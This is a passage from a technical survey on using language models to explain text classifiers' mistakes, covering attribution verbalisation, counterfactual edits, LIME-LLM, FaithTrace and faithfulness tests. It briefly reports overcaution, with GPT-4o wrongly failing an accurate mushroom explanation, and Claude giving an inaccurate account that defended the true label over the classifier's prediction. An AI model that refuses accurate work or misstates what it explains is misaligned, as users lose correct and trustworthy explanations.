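Ajwani and colleagues recommend asking for reasons in support of several answers. They also recommend passing on as many of the deciding model's intermediate signals as possible, especially when its decision may well be wrong. They did not test either recommendation.

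### Turning scores into sentences

Attribution scores are an obvious signal to pass on. A program runs the classifier, computes the attribution, sorts the words by the size of their scores and writes the top ones into a prompt. For the film review, the prompt might read:

> A classifier sorts film reviews into "positive" and "negative". For the review below it predicted "positive", with a probability of 0.62. The true label is "negative".
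>
> Review: Would never watch again. Absolutely terrible overall. The ending was decent.
>
> Scores: (decent, +3.0), (absolutely terrible, −1.4), (never watch again, −1.1), (everything else, 0). A score above 0 pushed the classifier towards "positive" and a score below 0 pushed it towards "negative".
>
> Explain in two sentences why the classifier got this review wrong. Use only the scores.

Like the weights, this example of a good answer is invented: "The word 'decent' pushed the classifier towards 'positive' by 3.0. 'Absolutely terrible' and 'never watch again' together pushed it the other way by only 2.5."

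A worse answer would be "The classifier was misled by the word 'decent' because it does not recognise faint praise." The scores support the part about "decent", but nothing in the prompt supports the explanation about faint praise, even though it makes the answer sound more insightful.

An explanation based on attribution scores can be wrong because the scores misrepresent the classifier or because the language model misdescribes the scores. A language model given only the scores can describe a bad attribution accurately but cannot correct it.

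In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) studied how to turn attribution scores into sentences for two BERT classifiers, one for IMDB reviews and one for AG News. They computed the scores with integrated gradients and, in a later revision of the study, used GPT-3.5 as of March 2023 to write the explanations. They got the most consistently accurate results when they rounded each score and put it right after its word, as in "definitely (0.75) a (0.14) girl (-0.31) movie (0.15)".

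Ten participants with a background in computational linguistics read texts together with explanations and guessed what BERT had predicted. On average, they guessed most accurately with GPT-3.5's explanations, and they also rated those highest. Yet GPT-3.5 did not follow the attribution scores reliably. For a news item that BERT had correctly classified as business, GPT-3.5 named "group" and "growth" as important words, though they had some of the lowest scores. Both words sound like business news, so GPT-3.5 may have chosen them based on the text rather than the scores.

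Feldhus and colleagues also tried templates, which are fixed sentences that a program completes with high-scoring words. Templates cannot misstate the scores, but participants found them less helpful than GPT-3.5's explanations. Neither kind of explanation did well at helping people detect wrong predictions. Eight participants rated this help on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, and GPT-3.5's explanations averaged 3 while the templates averaged 2.63.

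In *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024) explained predictions about house prices and school students, using tables of facts instead of texts. Their prompts listed the three features with the largest SHAP values, each with its value, its contribution and the average value. For example, one house had a second floor of 854 square feet, which added about $12,758 to the predicted price, compared with an average of 583 square feet. They used five versions of the prompt with different instructions, some of which required or forbade exact numbers. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu later extended the study to film reviews.

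Zytek and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 90 explanations each and did the rating themselves. For soundness, a score of 2 meant no errors, 1 meant something misleading and 0 meant an outright error. GPT-4 averaged 1.79 and GPT-3.5 averaged 1.21. The researchers think high-stakes decisions would require a consistent 2.

In a pilot study with 20 people, 12 preferred the written explanations and 4 preferred bar charts. Participants agreed more strongly that the written explanations helped them know when to trust the algorithm (3.86 out of 5, against 3.09 for the charts). But they saw only the best-rated explanations, and the study didn't test whether they trusted the right predictions. The toxicity experiment in the previous section showed that this can differ a lot from people's own ratings.

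*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up also tested on tables, used GPT-4o both to write explanations and to grade them. Explanations from a plain prompt averaged a perfect 4.0 out of 4 for accuracy. Adding one handwritten example to the prompt made the style much better but lowered accuracy to 3.3. Grading errors may account for part of that drop. The grades matched human judgments on 96% of 50 test cases, but the grader did badly on some of the datasets.

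The grader wrongly marked one explanation of a mushroom classification as inaccurate. The explanation had correctly reported that SHAP counted the mushroom's lack of odour and broad gills as evidence that it was poisonous. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training made GPT-4o overcautious about mushrooms. GPT-4o may also have relied on what it knew about mushrooms instead of the scores. A model that explains misclassified inputs routinely faces this kind of conflict, because the scores favour a label that the text contradicts.

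Newer models still have this problem. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, explain unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education from SHAP values. The data were again tables, and the decisions were not necessarily mistakes. Particular values in a person's record triggered plausible but false statements from the models. Some social groups had those values more often, so they got less faithful explanations. Using a more faithful language model removed this difference between the groups.

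A simple program can catch some of these errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the finished explanation. A fixed rule compares them with the SHAP table, and any mismatch goes back to the model that wrote the explanation, with a correction. This check would catch an explanation that claimed "decent" had pushed the film review towards "negative", but not the remark about faint praise, which has no rank, sign or value to compare.

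### Three language models explain film reviews

Lungu and Trăușan-Matu applied the method to whole texts and deliberately included wrong predictions. They computed LIME and SHAP scores for their DistilBERT classifier and gave the scores to ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA. They do not name exact versions, but they cite the reports on GPT-4, Claude 3 and the original LLaMA, so their results come from models that are now old.

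In all five prompts, they told the language model to write its explanation as an easy narrative without mentioning any scores.

| Prompt | Addition to the basic request |
|---|---|
| P1 | None |
| P2 | The readers know nothing about machine learning, so be brief |
| P3 | Describe the most important words and how they contribute |
| P4 | A description of the format of the scores |
| P5 | Be objective and brief, with no reasons of your own and no comments on the review |

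They first tried a third explanation method, Anchors, but dropped it. Anchors returns a list of words that are enough, with high probability, to keep the prediction the same when the rest of the text changes. The list has no scores, so it doesn't show which label a word favored. The list often included "not". In a review that contains both "not bad" and "would not watch again", "not" could have favored either label, and the language models supplied their own interpretation.

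With LIME and SHAP, the explanations of correct predictions were generally good. Both methods score single words, though, and when several neighbouring words pushed the prediction the same way, the language models often described the phrase correctly but gave only its first word's score. LLaMA handled such phrases best. These mistakes with scores are one reason the prompts forbade numbers.

The explanations of wrong predictions were worse. Several times the language models added remarks of their own, apparently because they had detected that the prediction was wrong. Claude also based its explanation on the words that supported the *correct* sentiment. When Lungu and Trăușan-Matu told it what the classifier had actually predicted, Claude changed the stated prediction but not its account of the most important words. For the film review, this would mean claiming that the classifier predicted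 "positive" because of "never watch again" and "absolutely terrible".

When Claude was allowed to cite scores, it gave stronger evidence for the opposite sentiment than for the prediction it was supposed to explain. ChatGPT and LLaMA showed no such pattern.

The paper concludes that Claude had recognised the mistake and shifted its explanation towards the right answer. But Claude may have written the first of its two explanations without knowing what the classifier had predicted. None of the five prompts, as printed in the paper, includes the predicted label, so the explainer had to work it out from the scores, which for a long review means adding up hundreds of decimals. With LIME, even a correct sum would not be enough, because the word weights give a prediction only together with a constant, which the prompts left out. Claude may have relied instead on the sentiment that any reader would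 see in the review. This cannot explain the second explanation, which Claude wrote after it had been given the prediction. The prompt therefore needs to state the predicted label, but that may not be enough.

The language models were bad at adding up decimals. In one explanation of a "negative" prediction, ChatGPT named a passage with a score of −0.174 as the most influential, then mentioned another with a score about twice as large. The mistake was visible only because this explanation included scores. Under the five standard prompts, a reader would have seen a confident ranking and had no way to check it. It seems safer to have a program add up the scores for each phrase before prompting, so that the language model only has to describe the totals.

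Prompt P5 was meant to stop the language models from adding remarks, and it worked "up to a limit", in the paper's words. Some remarks may be worth keeping, though. When the models were free to comment on the "decent" review, they correctly pointed out that the weight on the word was abnormal, which is useful to someone trying to understand the error. Remarks become a problem when a language model presents its own opinion as the classifier's reason, so a prompt could instead ask for the scores first and for any comments separately.

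The explanations also helped Lungu and Trăușan-Matu notice apparent label errors, since a summary of the top words makes it easy to see when the review, the prediction and the label don't fit together. Besides the "Masterpiece" review, they list a review of the cancelled television series *Buddy Faro* that they believe is wrongly labelled "positive". But that label looks reasonable, because the reviewer praises the premise and the actors, and what he calls a shame is apparently that the series "never had a chance". If the label is correct, the classifier made an ordinary mistake, and the explanation made it look like an error in the data.

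### How far four misclassified reviews go

Lungu and Trăușan-Matu inspected the explanations by hand. They report that the patterns were frequent and appeared consistently across experiments, but they give no counts, so readers can't tell how often Claude defended the wrong label or how often P5 failed.

The number of experiments is itself doubtful. They report 480 and show how they got there:

3 language models × 2 attribution methods × 5 prompts × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 480

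The last four factors are numbers of reviews: two that the classifier correctly called positive, two correctly called negative, two wrongly called positive and two wrongly called negative. They should apparently be added, which makes eight reviews and 3 × 2 × 5 × 8 = 240 runs. Half of the runs would concern wrong predictions, but they would cover only four reviews. Thirty explanations of one review show a good deal about how the language models behave on that review, but much less about how they would behave on another. The made-up reviews, such as the "decent" one, are not included in this count, and the paper does not report how many there were.

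Their claims about the classifier's bias need similar care. They write that it misclassifies long reviews, those of more than 300 words, as "positive" roughly five times more often than as "negative". They do not print the counts behind this, but the paper's overall figures allow a rough check. The dataset has 25,000 positive and 25,000 negative reviews. Recall, the share of positive reviews that the classifier found, was 0.8586. Precision, the share of its "positive" predictions that were correct, was 0.9154. From these it follows that

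- the classifier found 0.8586 × 25,000 ≈ 21,500 positive reviews and missed about 3,500;
- it predicted "positive" 21,465 / 0.9154 ≈ 23,400 times, of which about 2,000 were wrong.

Over the whole dataset, then, the classifier leaned towards "negative". The claim about long reviews could still be true, but only if the other reviews leaned the opposite way even more strongly. Suppose that long reviews produced 1,200 of the 5,500 errors, 1,000 wrongly positive and 200 wrongly negative. The remaining reviews would then have about 1,000 wrongly positive errors and 3,300 wrongly negative ones. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's other observation, that very short negative reviews tend to be classified as positive, unless medium-length reviews supply the excess of wrongly negative errors. The precision and recall may also refer to the "negative" label, in which case the two totals would swap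 and the overall lean would be towards "positive". Counting both kinds of error in each of the paper's four length groups would settle the matter without a language model.

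## What is gained by querying the classifier or reading its internals?

An explainer that can run the classifier can test a guess about why it made an error. For example, replacing "decent" with a word of zero weight makes the invented classifier that relied on "decent" label the film review correctly, but the one that relied on "overall" still labels it "positive".

In several methods, a language model repeatedly rewrites the text, the classifier labels each version, and the explanation comes from comparing the results. The explanation may be a single rewrite that changes the label, called a counterfactual edit, or a set of word weights that a program fits to many rewrites. These methods need only the classifier's outputs, so they also work on a classifier behind an online service. Methods that read gradients or internal features need a copy of the network.

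### Edits that change the prediction

Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2023), in *Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers*, developed an early method of this kind, later known as FLARE. A DistilBERT classifier labels a text, and a language model then receives three prompts:

1. The first gives the text and the predicted label, states that the classifier was correct, and requests the "latent features" that caused the prediction, such as tone or ambiguity.
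2. The second requests the words in the text that go with those features.
3. The third requests a new version that changes as few of those words as possible "in order to change the label".

The classifier then labels the new version, and the edit succeeds if the prediction changes. The result does not go back to the language model, so this is a single pass.

The table gives the percentage of successful edits on 250 texts from each dataset. SNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

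| Language model | IMDB | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 97.2 | 37.2 | 39.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 86.4 | 36.7 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4 | 98.0 | 84.8 | 70.4 |

GPT-4 did far better than the older models on AG News and SNLI, but on AG News it also rewrote much more of the text. Its edits there had an average similarity to the original of 0.63, compared with about 0.88 for the other two models.

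Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider the latent features informative about why the classifier chose its label. For a pair of sentences about teenage girls talking next to lockers, GPT-4 listed "subject consistency, action consistency, object consistency". These are good reasons for the true label, and they would fit any classifier that got the pair right. The first two prompts did help GPT-3.5 write effective edits, since its success rate on IMDB fell from 86% to 59% without them. But that doesn't show that the classifier used the features GPT-3.5 listed.

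In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) compared language models with older, more specialised methods. They sampled 1,000 texts from SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, and 1,000 from QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The classifiers were versions of BERT.

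Two of the five methods, HotFlip and CLOSS, use the classifier's gradients. HotFlip picks the replacement words that should move the prediction most, even if they sound odd, while CLOSS picks only from words that fit the context. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 with extra training on pairs of original and edited sentences. FIZLE, from the group behind FLARE, prompts a language model, here GPT-4 Turbo. Its guided version first prompts the model for a list of important words.

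The table gives the share of edits that changed the prediction and the perplexity of the edited texts. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under GPT-2, so lower values suggest more natural writing.

| Method | SST-2, changed | SST-2, perplexity | QNLI, changed | QNLI, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 653 | 88% | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 489 | 99% | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 139 | 39% | 80 |
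| FIZLE, plain | 88% | 277 | 42% | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 312 | 26% | 80 |

The language models wrote the most natural edits, but on the QNLI dataset most of those edits didn't change the classifier's prediction. Even fewer did when the models listed the important words first. McAleese and Keane suggest that on some datasets, nobody can reliably tell which words matter to the classifier without access to its gradients.

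A failed edit is ambiguous, however. GPT-4 Turbo may not have changed whether the sentence answered the question, or it may have changed this and the classifier missed it because it relied on something else, such as words that the question and the sentence share. The second case would be a useful finding about the classifier, but it is counted as a failed edit in the success rate.

### Letting the classifier choose the edit

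In *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025) tried two ways of using the classifier to give the language model more help.

In guided generation, gradient-based attribution identifies the quarter of the words that matter most to the classifier's prediction, and the prompt lists them as words to change. In guided validation, the language model writes five candidates for an IMDB review or ten for an SNLI pair, and the classifier labels each one. A program then returns the candidate closest to the original among those with the target label, or among all the candidates if none has it.

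The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The last column gives the average number of tokens that an edit inserted, deleted or replaced. MiCE, which masks important words and has a second model fill the gaps, is the specialised method used for comparison.

| Method | IMDB, changed | SNLI, changed | SNLI, size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 93% | 45% | 5.3 |
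| List of important words | 94% | 40% | 4.4 |
| Several candidates, checked | 99% | 84% | 3.7 |
| Both | 100% | 73% | 3.3 |
| FLARE, rerun | 89% | 20% | 2.2 |
| MiCE | 100% | 85% | 5.6 |

With candidate checking, Llama 3.1 nearly matched MiCE on SNLI, and it reached 87% when the prompt had ten worked examples instead of one. Its edits were also smaller and more natural than MiCE's, with a perplexity of 55 against 100. So later methods have closed the gap that McAleese and Keane found, at least on these datasets and with the best of three language models. GPT-4o-mini reached only 75% on SNLI, and Llama 2 reached 70%. Nguyen and colleagues did not test QNLI, where the gap was widest.

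The improvement came more from choosing among candidates than from writing better ones. If each SNLI candidate had an independent 45% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 99.7% of the time (1 − 0.55¹⁰). The actual figure was 84%, so all ten failed for about one pair in six.

Lists of important words helped little, although the language models followed them. On SNLI, the models changed 70% to 75% of the listed words, compared with at most 40% without a list. But they sometimes deleted a word or replaced it with a synonym. In one IMDB review, GPT-4o-mini replaced "look" with "glance" and made similar swaps, and the prediction stayed the same. Nguyen and colleagues add that the words behind the current prediction may not be the words that would produce a different one.

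### The edit that explains an error

None of these success rates shows how well the methods work on errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept only correct predictions. The other two studies mention no such filter, so their samples probably included some errors, but they don't report results for errors separately.

Explaining an error requires a different kind of edit from explaining a correct prediction. Suppose a classifier correctly labels "The acting was terrible" as negative. Changing "terrible" to "wonderful" makes both the prediction and the true label positive. This is expected, because an accurate classifier should change its prediction when the meaning changes. For a misclassified input, the useful edit keeps the meaning, and therefore the true label, but changes the prediction to match that label.

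We can write this down. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for a text x, t(x) the true label and d(x, x′) the size of the edit that turns x into x′. The usual counterfactual edit is the x′ that

minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

For a misclassified input, we want the x′ that

minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = t(x) and t(x′) = t(x)

A program can check f(x′), the classifier's label for the edited text, by running the classifier, but a person or another language model has to decide whether t(x′), the correct label, is still the same as before the edit.

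The film review shows how an instruction to "change the label" can go wrong. The totals in the table are the two invented classifiers' log-odds of "positive" for each of four edits to the review, assuming that all new words have zero weight.

| Version of the review | Total if "decent" has +3.0 | Total if "overall" has +3.0 | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.5 | +0.5 | negative |
| "decent" becomes "passable" | −2.5 | +0.5 | negative |
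| "overall" becomes "throughout" | +0.5 | −2.5 | negative |
| "Absolutely terrible" appears twice | −0.9 | −0.9 | negative |
| "Would watch again. Absolutely wonderful overall. The ending was decent." | +3.0 | +3.0 | positive |

If a language model takes "the label" to mean the review's real sentiment, it will turn the complaints into praise, as in the last row. Both classifiers still predict "positive", which is now correct. The edit has changed the true label but not the prediction, and we need the opposite.

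Stating the target label explicitly avoids this misunderstanding, but it isn't enough. A language model can get the classifier to label the review "negative" by repeating "absolutely terrible". This edit corrects both classifiers and keeps the true label, so it satisfies both conditions in the formula, but only the two synonym edits can show whether "decent" or "overall" caused the mistake. Synonyms were a reason for failure in the Nguyen experiments, but they are often the most informative replacements when the classifier has made an error.

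It also helps to record how far each edit moves the score, not just whether the label changes. When the margin is small, as it is here, many edits will change the label, and most will have little to do with the cause of the error. Replacing "decent" moves the first classifier's total about twice as far as repeating the complaint does.

A better instruction for a misclassified input might read:

> This film review is negative. Write ten versions that are still negative and mean the same. In each version, replace a different word or short phrase with a neutral alternative. Include words and phrases that seem unimportant. Do not make the criticism harsher or milder.

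A program would then run the classifier on all ten versions and rank the replacements by their effect on the margin. The request for unimportant words matters because without it a language model would probably start with "decent" and might never try "overall". None of the studies discussed here tested such an instruction.

### A classifier with its labels reversed

Nguyen and colleagues ran one experiment in which most predictions were wrong. They trained a simple classifier on IMDB reviews with the two labels swapped, so it learned to call praise "negative" and criticism "positive". It was right on only 17% of normal test reviews. The prompts included a worked example in which a review that began "Long, boring, blasphemous" counted as "positive".

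The language models had trouble adapting. With a list of important words, Llama 3.1 changed the prediction in 28% of cases, compared with 98% for an accurate classifier. With candidate checking, its success rate fell from 99% to 76%. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better, at 38% with the word list and 79% with candidate checking. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the language models relied on their own knowledge of positive and negative reviews. The high success rates on ordinary classifiers may therefore show only that the language model and the classifier label most film reviews the same way.

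The reversed classifier is meant as a stand-in for wrong decisions. It is a good test of whether explanations are faithful to the classifier, but it is a poor stand-in for an ordinary mistake. It labels a bad review "positive", so the language model has to turn the review into praise to change the label to "negative". After a successful edit, the classifier's label is still wrong, because the new text is a good review labeled "negative".

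On an ordinary mistake, the same habit would probably raise the success rate. When the target for a bad review is "negative", a language model that follows its own idea of the label will make the criticism stronger, and an ordinary classifier will probably then predict "negative". Many of the edits would resemble the repeated "absolutely terrible", correcting the prediction without isolating the cause of the error. A high success rate on real errors would therefore not be enough to show that the edits explain them.

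### Fitting word weights to rewritten texts

LIME uses many altered copies of the text, whereas a single edit tests only one change. It makes these copies by removing random words, so they can read like "movie bad", and a classifier trained on ordinary sentences may respond unusually to such fragments. Two recent methods have a language model write fluent copies instead.

*LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate paraphrases, which the classifier then labels. It also returns the set of edits most relevant to changing the prediction. Angiulli and colleagues report that its explanations are richer and easier to interpret than those of standard LIME.

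Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, object that a free paraphrase can change vocabulary, word order and tone all at once. If the prediction then changes, no calculation can tell which of those changes was responsible. Their own method, LIME-LLM, controls what may change:

1. A program chooses a set of words to mask.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fills the gaps and leaves every other word exactly as it was. This produces one new text for each set of masked words.
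3. In half of the 20 texts, the fillings should keep the predicted label ("neutral infill"). In the other half they should push the text towards a different label ("boundary infill"), and the prompt forbids synonyms for the important masked words.
4. The classifier scores all 20 texts.
5. A program fits a weighted sum to the scores, as in LIME. Texts count for more if they share more words with the original and are closer to it in meaning.

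The tests used 50 texts each from SST-2, HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences). They measured agreement with the words human annotators marked as important. In the table, a random ranking would score 0.5 and perfect agreement is 1.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
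| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues describe these results as improvements in fidelity, but agreement with annotators measures plausibility. They also kept only correct predictions, to test explanations of the classifier's "valid decision logic rather than its error modes". When the classifier is wrong, a good explanation may have to disagree with a person's reasons for the true label, as the crowd-worker experiments showed.

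The advantage also depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1 in place of Claude, LIME-LLM scored 0.578 on SST-2 and 0.550 on HateXplain, below integrated gradients on both. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

LIME's results look strange. A useless ranking should score about 0.5, but LIME scored 0.255 on CoLA. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, the best score in the table for each dataset. One possible reason is that LIME's weights always explained the same fixed label, whatever the classifier had predicted. This would reverse its scores on CoLA and HateXplain, where the researchers had excluded the acceptable sentences and the harmless posts, and average them out to about 0.5 on SST-2, which had equal numbers of positive and negative texts. The scores in the table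 fit this pattern, but the paper does not state which label LIME explained, so this remains a guess. Even so, the possibility makes the comparison with LIME hard to trust.

Both of LIME-LLM's instructions would cause problems on a misclassified input. For the film review, neutral infill has to preserve the wrong label, "positive". With "never watch again" and "absolutely terrible" still in place, the language model might do this by calling the ending "magnificent". Boundary infill aims for "negative", so the model might call the ending "dreadful". Neither instruction is likely to produce "passable", the replacement that isolates the weight on "decent".

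Another difficulty is that, for boundary infill, LIME-LLM prefers to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. If the error comes from the word "overall", few of the 20 texts may be useful for testing that word's effect. Long inputs make this worse, since 20 texts give little information about the separate effects of 200 words. Mihaila and colleagues tested only short inputs and list longer ones as an open question.

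### Letting GPT-4o calculate the attributions

In FLARE and LIME-LLM, researchers decide in advance how to query the classifier. In the 2026 study *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues instead let GPT-4o choose some of the queries and calculate the attributions itself. The classifier was BioLinkBERT, a relative of BERT for biomedical text, which they had trained to judge whether a medical study used rigorous methods.

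GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) first had to define "importance". As the prompt required, it then called a function that masked each token of the text in turn and returned the classifier's new scores. In ten further rounds, it chose 10 to 30 combinations of tokens to mask, and it could see all the earlier results. Finally, it revised its definition and scored every token, 20 at a time. In one version of the experiment, GPT-4o saw the tokens and the criteria for rigour. In the other, it saw only the tokens' numbers, so it did not know what the text was about.

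The test used 200 studies, 20 from each tenth of the classifier's probability range. The sample included many uncertain predictions, and BioLinkBERT got 59 of the 200 wrong.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers masked tokens in order of their supposed importance and recorded how much the probability of "rigorous" moved in the expected direction. They did this separately for tokens with positive scores and tokens with negative scores. A higher number means a more faithful attribution.

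| Method | All tokens | Tokens scored as supporting "rigorous" | Tokens scored as opposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o, numbers only | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, with the text | 0.029 | 0.049 | −0.021 |

GPT-4o did much worse than the two standard methods, SHAP and integrated gradients. The negative values mean that masking the tokens it scored as opposing "rigorous" tended to lower the probability of "rigorous", when it should have raised it. Swapping all the signs didn't help. The standard methods agreed moderately with each other (a correlation of 0.37), but GPT-4o's scores had almost no correlation with either. GPT-4o counted the word "pilot" as evidence of rigour, whereas it was evidence against rigour according to both standard methods and the appraisal criteria.

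Zhou and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o could not turn the results of masking tokens into correct importance scores. A shortage of queries doesn't explain the failure, because GPT-4o saw the result of masking each token, about 400 per text on average, plus 100 to 300 combinations. SHAP needed only 86 altered versions for a text of 512 tokens. GPT-4o also defined importance sensibly, in almost every case as the change in predicted probability after masking.

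Most of that work did not need a language model. A program could compute a simple attribution from the single-token results, without arithmetic errors, by subtracting the probability after masking each token from the probability before. The study did not include this baseline, so we don't know how faithful its attributions would have been. GPT-4o was also the slowest method and cost about $1 per text.

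This is one of the few text studies with a substantial number of errors, but Zhou and colleagues do not report results for the errors separately. They repeated the analysis with only the 141 correct predictions and found no notable change. This suggests that SHAP and integrated gradients were not much less faithful on the errors, though this comparison could miss a modest difference. For example, if the average score for the correct predictions were 0.01 above the average for all 200, the average for the errors would be 0.034 below that for the correct predictions. The result also comes from only one model and one set of prompts, which had no worked examples, and newer models may handle long lists of numbers better.

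### Reading the classifier's internals

Integrated gradients uses the network's gradients, but it only produces a score for each token. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (May 2026) introduces FaithTrace, a method that connects an image classifier's internals to phrases.

FaithTrace starts with 130 candidate phrases for each prediction. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of them from the name of the predicted label alone, and Qwen2.5-VL writes the other 30 from the picture and the label. These candidates are ordinary plausible explanations, and FaithTrace uses the classifier's internals to choose among them.

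Just before its final step, the classifier represents an image as a list of numbers, called features. FaithTrace relates these features to phrases such as "wetland habitat" using CLIP, a separate model that places images and phrases in a shared space so that a phrase lies close to the images it describes. A linear map translates the classifier's features into that space. FaithTrace can then calculate which small change to the features would bring the image closer to "wetland habitat".

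The remaining question is whether that change raises the score of the predicted label. If z is the list of features, g(z) the score and v the direction for the phrase, scaled to length 1, then

influence of the phrase = ∇g(z) · v

A phrase's influence is the directional derivative, the slope of the score in the direction of the phrase. In an invented example with two features, the gradient ∇g(z) is (2, −1) and the phrase's direction is (0.6, 0.8). The influence is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a step of length 0.1 towards the phrase raises the score by about 0.04. FaithTrace ranks the candidates by influence and returns the highest.

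The FaithTrace study, unlike most of the text studies, tested errors separately, using 100 misclassified images for each of five classifiers. On four of them, FaithTrace's top three phrases had about two to three times the average influence of the best competing method's, and the gap was wider on the fifth. On every classifier, at most 2% of FaithTrace's phrases had a negative influence, compared with at least 18% for the best competing method.

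These figures are less impressive than they look because FaithTrace is evaluated on the same influence score it uses to select phrases, so it will naturally do well. A second measure uses larger steps towards and away from each phrase and tracks how far the predicted label's score is above the next highest label's. FaithTrace also did best on this measure, but the measure uses the same phrase directions, so any error in the translation to CLIP would affect it too.

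The random baseline picks phrases from the candidate list without using the classifier. On the misclassified images, 59% to 74% of its top-three phrases had a negative influence. If the measure is sound, most of the plausible reasons the language models proposed for a wrong label would have lowered that label's score. An explainer without access to the classifier cannot filter them out.

One example of what the filter adds is a jay that a classifier mistook for a little blue heron. "Wetland habitat" had an influence of 0.059 on the heron score, while the phrases from the two older methods had negative influences, −0.009 and −0.011. But the ranking uses only the heron score, so a phrase that raised the heron and jay scores equally would rank just as high, although it wouldn't explain why the classifier chose the heron. The second measure partly addresses this by comparing the heron with its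 strongest rival, and "wetland habitat" also did far better than "bird in motion" on that measure.

Neither measure changes the picture. A more direct test, which the paper does not report, would replace the wetland with another background, keep the bird unchanged, and run the classifier again. All of the paper's evidence also comes from images, so it does not show whether the approach works for text. A text version would need a replacement for CLIP that connects a text classifier's features to descriptions of the text.

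## How can an explanation of an error be checked for faithfulness?

Replacing the wetland behind the jay would test one claim about one picture. The same approach works on a language model's explanation of a misclassified text, as long as the explanation implies something about how the classifier would behave if the text were different. A check has four steps:

1. Split the explanation into separate claims.
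2. Turn each claim into a prediction about how the classifier will respond to a change.
3. Make the change and run the classifier.
4. Make a similar change that the claim does not concern, and compare the results.

This routine for misclassified texts is a proposal. Researchers have tested its parts mostly on word attributions or on models that explain their own predictions, and they seldom report results for errors and correct predictions separately.

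### From claims to predictions

Suppose a language model explains the film review's misclassification this way: "The word 'decent' misled the classifier. It outweighed two complaints, because the classifier does not recognise faint praise." The table tests the three claims in this explanation on the first invented classifier, in which "passable" has no weight.

| Claim | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
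| "Decent" pushed the review towards "positive" | Deleting it lowers the probability of "positive" | The probability falls from 0.62 to 0.08 |
| "Decent" outweighed the two complaints | Deleting it moves the log-odds further than deleting both complaints | It moves them by 3.0, the complaints by 2.5 |
| The classifier does not recognise faint praise | Replacing "decent" with "passable" leaves the prediction at "positive" | The probability falls to 0.08 |

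The attribution scores could not settle whether the classifier overrates faint praise, but a single query gives strong evidence that it does not. A fair test would also try "fine", "acceptable" and "not bad", since a classifier could overrate most faint praise and still ignore "passable".

It is best to write the predictions down before running the classifier, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. A claim such as "the mixed tone confused the classifier" gives no prediction unless somebody can say which change of tone would remove the error. Without a prediction, the claim is untested and should not count as a pass.

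The comparison in step 4 matters because any edit can move the score a little. Deleting "ending" from the film review leaves the probability at 0.62, so the drop after deleting "decent" is not just an effect of shortening the text. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) uses similar controls on a related problem. The experimenter edits the input according to the reason a model gave for its choice, then asks the model to choose again. One control uses different content of the same length, and another controls for the edit's position.

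An explanation can also pass by luck. The film review has eleven words, so picking one at random gives a 9% chance of naming the word with the largest effect. An explainer that reads the review will do much better than random, even without information about the classifier. A stricter control is therefore to have the same language model explain the mistake from the text and the two labels alone. If these blind explanations pass as often as the ones based on scores, the scores have added nothing. The comparison needs many errors, because a blind explainer would probably name "decent" for this review as well.

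Asking another language model whether the explanation is faithful is a poor substitute for these checks. A model that sees only the text and the explanation has no access to the classifier either, and may reward what sounds right. GPT-4o may have done this when it marked down an accurate account of why a classifier labeled a mushroom poisonous. Language models are better suited to narrower jobs, such as splitting an explanation into claims or drafting neutral replacements. People can spot-check that work, and a program can run the classifier and compare the numbers.

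### Deleting words and keeping words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language tasks, defined two measures that later studies often use. Let m(x) be the classifier's probability for the predicted label when it reads the text x, and let r be the words that the explanation names. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

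If the named words mattered, deleting them should lower the probability, so high comprehensiveness is good. If the words were enough for the prediction, they should produce about the same probability on their own, so a low value for sufficiency is good. (Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency.)

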